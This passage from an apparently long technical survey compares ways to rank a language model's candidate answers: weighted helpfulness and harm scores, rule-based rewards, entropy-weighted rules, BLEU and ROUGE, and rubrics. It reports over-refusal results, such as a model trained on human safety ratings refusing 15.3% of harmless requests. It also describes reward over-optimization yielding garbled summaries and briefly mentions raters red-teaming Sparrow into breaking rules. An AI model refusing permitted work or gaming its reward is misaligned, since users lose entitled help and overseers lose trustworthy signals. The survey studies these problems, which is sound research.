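where each P is the predicted probability that raters would say the answer has that quality. The model that wrote the candidates also made these predictions, which took only a few extra tokens per candidate. For the safety training data, an answer counted as safe only if at least two of three raters cleared it on every one of Google's safety objectives.

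The last two terms of the formula favor specific and interesting answers over bland ones. Thoppilan and colleagues report that a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. In the formula, a perfectly sensible answer that is neither specific nor interesting gets 3 points. An answer with probabilities of 0.7 for sensible, 0.9 for specific and 0.5 for interesting gets 2.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.5, so it ranks higher. If no candidate passes the threshold, the system needs a standard reply or a second round of sampling.

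Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answered questions with the help of web searches, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 short rules for it, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies, which provided data for preference models. In another, each rater was given a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and then reported whether it had, which provided data for a model that predicts rule violations. Both kinds of model were used to rank candidate replies at answer time and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

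When raters tried to make the finished system break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Asking about one rule at a time shows the developer which rule the system broke, which a general label such as "harmful" does not. But raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and Glaese and colleagues warn that the list of rules was far from complete. Rules can also conflict with helpfulness. When a user asks where to invest their savings, the reply they would find most helpful may break the rule on financial advice.

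Developers have published less about how they currently combine the two goals. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by priority but does not give a formula for ranking candidates. Mu and colleagues published a complete calculation in 2024, with code, but they used a simplified example policy that they say does not reflect any real one. Their paper therefore does not show what OpenAI's products use today.

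### What the combining rule decides

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the policy writes four candidates. A gives full instructions for a strong poison, B gives instructions for a milder product with warnings, C offers general tips, and D only suggests calling a professional. One critic scores their helpfulness, and another estimates how likely each is to lead to harm.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Probability of harm | Helpfulness − 10 × harm | Helpfulness − 5 × harm | With a harm limit of 0.02 |
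|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.30 | 6.0 | **7.5** | Removed |
| B | 7 | 0.05 | **6.5** | 6.75 | Removed |
| C | 5 | 0.01 | 4.9 | 4.95 | **5** |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The critics' scores are the same in every column, but each rule gives a different winner. A wins if the ranker subtracts 5 times the probability of harm, B wins if it subtracts 10 times, and C wins under the limit. With a general weight w, A and B tie when 9 − 0.30w = 7 − 0.05w, which gives w = 8. A wins for weights below 8, B between 8 and 50, C between 50 and 300, and D above 300.

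The weight is the number of points of helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid one harm that was sure to happen. Raters in the Anthropic study chose the more helpful answer or the more harmful one, but nobody asked them how much risk of harm they would accept for a more helpful answer. More comparisons of the same kind would improve the numbers in the second and third columns but would not help the developer set the weight.

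Adding the scores of a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model involves a value judgement, even when the weights are equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of one point means that about 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. With equal weights, an answer that about 73% of raters would choose as more helpful therefore ties with one that about 73% would choose as less harmful, whether the harm is a rude remark or a poisoning.

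A hard limit still trades helpfulness against risk, and the trade-offs are extreme near the threshold. With a limit of 0.02, an excellent answer with a risk of 0.021 ranks below a useless one with a risk of 0.019. Below the limit, risk no longer counts, so an answer with a risk of 0.019 ranks above a risk-free one that is very slightly less helpful. The result also depends heavily on accurate probabilities. If the harm model underestimated B's risk as 0.015, B would pass the limit and win.

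A developer can estimate the weight by showing people whole candidates and asking which one the assistant should give. Choosing B over both A and C implies a weight between 8 and 50. The estimate will depend on whom the developer asks and what guidelines they receive. It will also vary with the type of harm, so a single weight is unlikely to suit insults, bad medical advice and weapons. A sensible compromise is to use a hard limit for the few harms that no amount of helpfulness could justify, and weights for the rest.

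### Adding rules about refusals to a helpfulness score

Mu and colleagues let the developer state how answers should rank, then calculate the weights that produce this order. They had found human ratings hard to control. When raters ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to users elsewhere. *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harm with a language model's, but Mu and colleagues object that its general instructions, such as choosing the less harmful response, leave the model to decide what is harmful.

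Their method, rule-based rewards, has five steps:

1. **Write a policy.** It sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, also acknowledges how they feel. For all other requests, the model should comply. These include borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text.
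2. **Break the policy into propositions.** These are 21 statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's morals. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the request. Answering in full is right for a harmless question and unacceptable where the policy requires a hard refusal.
3. **Grade each answer.** A language model receives the answer and one proposition at a time and replies yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, which is a number that describes the answer. Five further features give the probabilities that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.
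4. **Fit the weights.** For each training prompt, a language model writes four answers: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The policy determines their order, and an algorithm looks for weights that reproduce it.
5. **Add the results.** The total score is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model plus the weighted sum of the features.

In symbols, with φᵢ for the features and wᵢ for their weights,

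R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

and the loss for each pair of answers in the fourth step is

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 2.5 and a polite refusal 1.0. For the loss to be zero, the rules must add at least 2.5 more points to the refusal than to the instructions, which closes the gap of 1.5 and adds a lead of one. Because the fitting includes the helpfulness score, the weights adjust to whichever reward model is used. With at most 23 features per response type, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

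The method relies on the grader, so researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve its prompts. The largest grader then judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. Mu and colleagues also measured how often the total score ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. This happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests with the largest grader, and in 5.2% and 32.7% with the smallest. These error rates are the most relevant results for best-of-n, although the flaws were deliberate and probably easier to detect than differences between candidates from one policy.

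The main experiment used the total score in reinforcement learning. One model learned only from helpfulness data. Another also learned from people's ratings of answers to the safety prompts, and a third used the rules instead of those ratings. For the first three columns below, researchers on the team judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The last column comes from an automatic test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

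| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

Training on human ratings made the model refuse 15.3% of harmless requests. Using the rules reduced this to 3.0% but made the model somewhat less safe. The automatic test used the same kind of grader as the training, but Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, ranked the three models in the same order. Scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the models.

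F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding over-refusal, which is another value judgement. The model trained only for helpfulness gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the unsafe prompts, but it still has a higher F1 than the model with human ratings. A developer who could accept no unsafe content would choose the model with human ratings, even though its F1 is the lowest of the three.

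The over-refusal in this experiment came at least partly from unbalanced data, so it may not be inevitable with human ratings. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal as an example of a bad answer. The researchers added such refusals to all of them and trained again, which produced the model in the table. Better-balanced data might have reduced over-refusal further. The advantage of rules is that a developer can correct one and immediately regrade every answer, whereas new human ratings take much longer to collect.

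Rules can also correct an existing reward model. Adding them to the reward model trained on human ratings reduced over-refusals by 16%. Setting the rules' weights by hand instead of fitting them generally increased over-refusals, but sometimes also improved safety.

Using the method for best-of-n would take a fair amount of compute. With 15 propositions for a hard refusal, ranking 16 candidates means asking the grader 240 questions, so it would make sense to apply the rules only to prompts flagged by a classifier that takes little compute. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as essay writing. They suggest leaving qualities like coherence to the reward model and using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang. Rubrics for general quality are also harder to apply to subjective tasks.

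### Weighting many safety rules

Fitting weights requires answers in a known order, which a developer may not have for a long list of rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose setting the weights from the ratings alone. They took ten safety rules, on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 human-labelled pairs against each rule. For every rule, they then calculated the entropy of its ratings:

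H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers that received rating z. Entropy is zero if all answers get the same rating and highest if every rating is equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), where τ controls how strongly entropy counts and is normally 2. With two rules whose entropies are 1 and 2, the weights are 62% and 38%. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict all ten ratings and combined its predictions using these weights. On the safety part of RewardBench, a public set of test pairs for reward models, the result did better than the same approach with equal or random weights and a standard single-score model.

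A rule with evenly spread ratings can still be accurate, although the paper explains the correlation by likening such ratings to random guessing. Suppose a rule gives every preferred answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0. It is right about every pair, yet its entropy is the highest possible for two ratings because half of the answers get each one. A rule that gives every answer a 1 has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it can't distinguish any answers. The paper's proof that high-entropy rules end up with almost no weight in ordinary training assumes that such rules do not rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. The correlation is therefore a finding about these ten rules and the models that applied them. A developer with a few hundred labelled pairs can measure each rule's accuracy directly.

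Neither entropy nor accuracy measures how serious a violation is, so the developer still has to decide which rules matter most. ENCORE would give the same weight to a rule against insults and a rule against helping to poison someone if the two had the same entropy.

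## Comparison with word-overlap metrics

Reward models and rule-based graders both need a language model to read every candidate. A lexical metric such as BLEU or ROUGE only counts the words that a candidate shares with a reference answer, so it is very fast. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed one version of BLEU at 0.0008 seconds per answer, about a fiftieth of the time an 8-billion-parameter reward model took. They also found that BLEU matched people's choices almost as often as strong reward models did. But Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had found that ROUGE did no better than guessing at choosing between two good summaries. Most of the difference between these findings seems to come from who wrote the references and which answers the researchers compared.

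### ROUGE and BLEU on one example

Both metrics count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures for summaries. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps.

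Suppose the reference is "He is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his date" and the candidate is "He is cycling to the beach with her". The candidate contains six of the reference's ten words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.6. Those six are in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.6. The candidate contains five of the reference's nine word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.56.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that appear in the reference. Here it is 6/8 for single words, 5/7 for pairs, 4/6 for runs of three and 3/5 for runs of four. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating "beach". With pₙ for the four precisions, the formula is

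BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

where BP is the brevity penalty. For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words,

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of candidates shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well by leaving out everything uncertain. For an 8-word candidate and a 10-word reference, the penalty is e^(1 − 10/8) = e^(−0.25), or 0.78. The candidate's n-gram precisions have a geometric mean of 0.68, so its BLEU score is 0.78 × 0.68 = 0.53. If there are several references, BLEU accepts n-grams from any of them and calculates the penalty using the reference closest in length to the candidate.

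The table adds two more candidates of 8 words each.

| Candidate | Consistent with the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is cycling to the beach with her | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| He is not cycling to the beach tomorrow | No | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| His date tomorrow is a seaside bike ride | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The candidate that contradicts the reference has the highest ROUGE scores. The last candidate conveys everything in the reference, but its BLEU score is zero because the two share no three-word sequence. Many implementations add a small amount to each count to avoid exact zeros, but this candidate would still rank last.

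### Why researchers distrusted them

*Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) recounts an argument by Callison-Burch and colleagues: so many different translations get the same BLEU score that people are unlikely to find them all equally good. The first candidate in the table would still score 0.53 if it ended in "her with" or "in Norway". *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists further studies that found weak agreement with human judgement. In one, on text simplification, the correlation was very low and sometimes negative.

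Open-ended requests make the problem worse. Two good translations of a sentence must convey the same meaning, so they usually share many words, but two good birthday poems may share hardly any. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes a further problem, in which models trained on lexical scores began to write text that contained the right words but was not fluent.

Word-overlap metrics can agree poorly with human judgements partly because of the references they use. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared BLEU scores with human judgements of 22 translation submissions. All three new sets of references gave a higher correlation than the standard set, and paraphrases of the standard set gave the highest. Using several references at once did not improve the correlation further.

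### OpenAI's summarization study

Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts that their writers had summarized, and kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts they kept were about relationships. They chose not to train on a popular news dataset, partly because its reference summaries were poor. Raters gave those references an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of each article. The researchers examined 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it added information that was not in the article. A word-overlap metric would give candidate summaries higher scores for copying these faults.

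The study's raters received paid training, and for some practice comparisons they saw at once which summary the researchers preferred and why. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then recorded their preference and confidence on a nine-point scale. Most of the 64,832 comparisons have a single label. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. The most common choice among three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Many disagreements may therefore have come from things one of them had overlooked, although discussion can also make people conform.

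The researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds a little over three points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about eleven.

The next table shows how often several critics picked the same summary as a rater. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, as they would in best-of-n. The "imitation" models had learned only from example summaries. Only ROUGE used the reference.

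| Source of both summaries | Another rater | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | Reward model, 1.3 billion | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Imitation, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Imitation, 6.7 billion, on news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

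The larger reward model was about as accurate as another rater in every row, even on news, which it had never seen in training. ROUGE did slightly better than chance on summaries from the imitation models and no better than chance on those from the feedback-trained model. Summaries from the feedback-trained model were usually good, so the differences between them were subtle, and raters also agreed less often. On news, choosing the longer summary was seven points more accurate than ROUGE.

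ROUGE was also misleading for comparing whole models. People preferred the summaries from the feedback-trained models, but at the lowest temperature these models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models.

To test ranking directly, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller imitation model and chose the best using either ROUGE or one of three reward models. Raters then compared the chosen summaries with the reference summaries. As the number of samples grew, the quality of summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those chosen using any of the reward models.

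The reward models were good at detecting small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model preferred the original 97% of the time. It did less well when the better summary was shorter. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the larger model did so only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The smaller model also tended to favor summaries that asked for advice. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, it preferred the reference summary with "What should I do?" added to the end about 66% of the time, although the people posting were not asking for advice.

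Length also contributed to the study's main result. The feedback-trained models wrote summaries that were longer than the references, and adjusting for length reduced raters' preference for the models' summaries by about five percentage points. After this adjustment, raters would still have preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

Heavy training against a reward model eventually made the summaries worse. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the original policy. Raters' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, until higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the most heavily trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing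 logistics reasons". ROUGE has the same weakness, and in the best-of-n test quality fell after less selection with ROUGE than with reward models.

Gehrmann objects that the study did not compare its reward models with existing metrics of semantic similarity. One of these, BERTScore, compares a language model's representations of each word, so "terrified" can partly match "nervous". The objection is fair because the results show that a reward model was much better than ROUGE with Reddit users' own summaries as references, but not how well a better metric or better references would have done.

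### BLEU with references from strong models

Chang and colleagues tested better references. They took 900 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and excluded ties. They then had several language models answer each prompt and used those answers as references. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 pairs.

| Critic | Agreement with users |
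|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

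The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its detailed results give 77.6%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references was close to the reward models whichever figure is correct. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, each with one reference from Claude, did about as well as BLEU.

Gemini was one of the strongest models, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts drown out the useful ones. The brevity penalty is another likely cause. If two candidates have 100 and 120 words, the penalty gives the longer one a 31% advantage against a 160-word reference. Against a 450-word reference, it more than doubles the longer one's score relative to the other's, so BLEU measures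 little more than length. Developers who use BLEU should therefore ask for references about as long as the candidates will be.

Overlap with a good reference can reflect real quality. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion. On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can take many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The writing category also includes summarization and editing, where the source text determines much of the wording, which may explain BLEU's surprisingly good result on tasks with no single right answer.

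BLEU and a reward model also made partly different mistakes. Chang and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and averaged them, and the average agreed with users more often than either score did alone, even with a single reference. A developer who already has references can add BLEU to a reward model with almost no extra effort.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning, with eight sampled answers per prompt. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they trained on the 5,000 where the original model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote a little under half of the pool's reference answers, and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by a language model.

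| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, as many steps as reinforcement learning | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Models trained on BLEU scored within about two and a half points of those trained on the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and Llama scored slightly higher with BLEU. By comparison, the larger Qwen model scored only 35.3 when trained on random rewards. On creative tasks, that model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. Its factual claims were better supported with BLEU on two of three question sets and equally well supported on the third.

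The fourth column weakens the case for BLEU, because a developer who has references can also train a model to imitate them directly. With the same number of training steps, imitation beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. The human evaluation was also small. Two of the paper's own authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, but both figures include ties.

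Combining BLEU with the reward model did not help in training, although it had improved agreement with users. In a smaller run on 1,000 prompts, the combination averaged 43.9, against 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. The choice of references mattered more. References from Claude gave 42.4, while references from Gemini gave 34.6, hardly above the untrained model.

Later comparisons were less favourable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two Qwen models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6 across five benchmarks when trained with BLEU, 36.3 with imitation and 37.3 with a newer reward model. The random choice of prompts may explain part of the gap, since in one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, training with BLEU gave a score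 of 45.3 with hard prompts and 40.7 with random ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained with a reward model beat Chang and colleagues' Llama model by roughly 13 points on open-ended benchmarks. The two models came from separate projects, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

Jiang and colleagues got better results from references by matching only their keywords. A language model first lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks keywords for each point, which make up about 15% of the reference. A candidate scores well if it contains these keywords in a similar order. Short programs also score its length and formatting, and the final score is the average of the keyword and program scores. With this reward, the larger model averaged 39.8, which was 2.5 points more than with the reward model. This method penalizes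 paraphrases less because it ignores most words in the reference.

### Why the results differ

BLEU's only information about what makes an answer good comes from the references. A reference written by Claude already has a particular selection of facts, arrangement and length, and BLEU measures how closely a candidate matches them. The drop to 60.9% with a very small model's references is strong evidence for this explanation, because the formula was the same. In the 2020 study, the references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and people often preferred a model's summary to the user's.

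The answers being compared also differed. Chatbot Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, one of which may be much stronger. Stiennon and colleagues compared two samples from one model, which is a harder test and closer to best-of-n. *References Matter* (2025) similarly found that metrics correlated better with human judgement on summaries from older systems than on those from large language models. The 74.2% figure therefore probably overstates how well BLEU would choose among 16 candidates from one good policy.

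The training results are some evidence that BLEU can also rank answers from a single model, since the algorithm compared eight samples from the same policy and the policy improved. But the Qwen policies were base models that often failed to follow the instruction at all, so their samples probably varied much more than those of a finished chat assistant.

### When a lexical metric is a sound choice

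Lexical metrics work best when every prompt has a trusted reference and the task leaves little freedom in wording. *EVA* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, uses the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as its reward for open-ended questions with a known answer. Lexical metrics also suit translation, although small trained metrics may be a better choice. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on difficult pairs of translations. It picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

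References can also be cheap when a developer needs them only once. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 for answers from several models to 50,000 prompts. An assistant that ranks candidates while a user waits would need a new reference for each request. A stronger model could write it, but the developer could then show the user that answer instead of ranking the candidates.

A reference also limits the quality that the metric can measure. A copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so a better output with different wording scores lower. This matters little when a small model learns from a much stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to write the references.

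For some requests, no reference can adequately represent a good answer. Good wedding speeches can share almost no wording, and good advice on whether to leave a job depends on what the person values. A developer could use the other candidates as references and choose the one most similar to the rest, but this favours the most typical answer, so it works poorly for poems. A lexical metric is also unsafe as the only check for harm, since a single "not" can reverse medical advice while barely changing the word overlap.

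## Comparison with programs, checklists and rubrics

A lexical metric compares outputs with an example answer. Programs, checklists and rubrics contain an explicit standard for a good output, written in code or words, so a developer can read and change it.

### Turning a rubric into a score

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to recommending cool running water, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending butter, which is a fault. Let gₖ be 1 if the judge model decides that description k fits the candidate and 0 if it doesn't, and let wₖ be the description's weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score as

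score = [Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ those with negative weights, and Σ all of them. An answer that recommends water, leaves out the doctor and avoids butter scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations with rubrics written by doctors, instead subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights alone, so the same answer scores 5/8, or about 0.63. The two formulas always rank the candidates for one prompt in the same order, because both depend only on points earned minus penalties. But the scores themselves differ, which matters to a developer who wants to reject every answer below a fixed score. For example, a blank answer scores 0 on HealthBench's formula but 0.2 on the other, where it gets credit for not recommending butter.

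Adding up weights also lets minor points make up for a serious omission. An answer that leaves out the water but mentions the doctor and avoids butter gets 0.5, although it fails to treat the burn. Ties are also common, since weights of 5, 3 and 2 allow only seven different totals and some of 16 candidates must therefore tie. Longer rubrics and graded verdicts reduce the number of ties.

Rubrics have advantages over reward models. When a candidate loses, the developer can see which criterion it failed. If the criterion is wrong, the developer can rewrite it and rescore every candidate the same day, as with the safety rules that Mu and colleagues used. A rubric also needs no human comparisons, so it can work in a language or subject where nobody has collected any.

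The main objection to rubrics is that they include only what someone wrote down. An answer about a burn can meet every criterion and still be patronizing, or wrong about something the rubric doesn't cover. This matters less when written criteria capture more of what people prefer.

### How much preference fits into written criteria

Spangher and colleagues predicted people's decisions in 42 tasks across seven fields, using programs alone, programs plus rubrics, and a model trained on the texts themselves. Some decisions came from gatekeepers, such as editors who accept or reject a paper, some from experts who pick the best few works, and some from communities that vote.

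The researchers found criteria by showing language models successful and unsuccessful texts and asking what distinguished them. For stories, the strongest criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and a rhythm that works when read aloud. The researchers implemented each criterion both as a program and as a prompt for a judge model. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the texts resembles a reward model, but it learned from a label on each text instead of from comparisons between texts.

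They scored each critic by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic gets 1. The articulated share is the part of the trained model's advantage over guessing that programs and rubrics achieve:

articulated share = (AUC of programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of trained model − 0.5)

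For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, this is (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%. The table shows this task and five others.

| Decision to predict | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Trained model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of changes to software | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
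| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted answers to programming questions | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Editors' annual list of the best very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All of it |

A high articulated share doesn't mean a critic is good. Rubrics matched the trained model on the editors' list, but neither predicted the list well. Overall, experts' selections had the highest articulated shares and community votes the lowest.

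Programs did poorly even in some fields where answers seem easy to check. On a mathematics forum, automatic correctness checks had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which answer the asker accepted. Many of the competing answers were probably correct, so the asker's choice depended on other things, such as how clearly each one explained its steps.

The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. On jokes, the best single criteria were shareability (0.613) and misdirection followed by a reveal (0.607). Misdirection helps explain how jokes work. Shareability explains less, because to apply it the judge model has to predict whether people will like the joke. Spangher and colleagues suggest that language models have learned enough about popular jokes to do this. A criterion can therefore work well when a language model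 is the judge but do little to help a person understand the standard.

### Misleading cues and missing criteria

A trained model can score well by using cues that have little to do with quality. For stories, Spangher and colleagues listed 70 of them, including very short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. When they statistically removed these cues from the trained model's scores, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. If the rubrics' AUC stays at 0.665, the articulated share rises from 57% to about 70% (0.165/0.237).

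In ten of the 13 tasks where the researchers tried the correction, it brought the trained model down to the level of the rubrics or below. They consider those ten results uninformative because the correction can also remove real quality. If a longer story is also better, removing the effect of length removes some of the improvement too. They prefer to give the rubrics the same cues, which makes the comparison fairer. On stories, this raised the rubrics' AUC to about 0.69, and adding the trained model's score raised it by a further 0.099, so the trained model had learned something about stories that neither the criteria nor the listed cues contained. The size of the gap is much less certain for many of the other tasks.

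The researchers also tested whether better rubrics would close the gap:

- Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC on stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.
- Better prompts for the judge added at most 0.05 on any task, and an ideal judge model would have added an estimated 0.031 at most.
- More complex ways of combining the criteria made almost no difference.
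- The gap was no larger for texts that the language model could have seen before the study, so memorized texts don't explain it.

The figure of 0.668 underestimated what rubrics could achieve. When the researchers added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC on stories rose to 0.703. In 10 of 13 tasks, the added criteria helped more than the researchers had estimated undiscovered criteria would. With these criteria and an allowance for those still missing, the average share that rubrics failed to capture fell from 38% to 21%. On stories, the articulated share rose to about 73%. The gap remained in most tasks, but other searches can articulate a good part of what one search misses.

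No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert might have done better than any of the automatic searches. The recorded decisions are also imperfect measures of quality, since citations partly measure attention and software maintainers may reject good code that their project doesn't need. For most tasks, the data can't separate shared taste from individual differences.

The amount of training data also matters. On two tasks involving bounties for answers to mathematics and programming questions, the model added nothing to the rubrics and known cues when it was trained on an eighth of the data, or roughly 2,400 texts. With all the data, it added 0.013 and 0.006. A developer with only a few thousand labels may therefore lose little by using a rubric.

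### Choosing between texts

The AUC for stories compares texts written for different prompts, but a ranker has to choose among answers to one prompt. Spangher and colleagues tested this kind of choice on 523 story prompts that had both popular and unpopular entries. A random pick was popular 54.2% of the time, the rubrics' pick 66.7% and the trained model's pick 72.8%. Only the trained model picked a popular story on 101 prompts, and only the rubrics did on 69.

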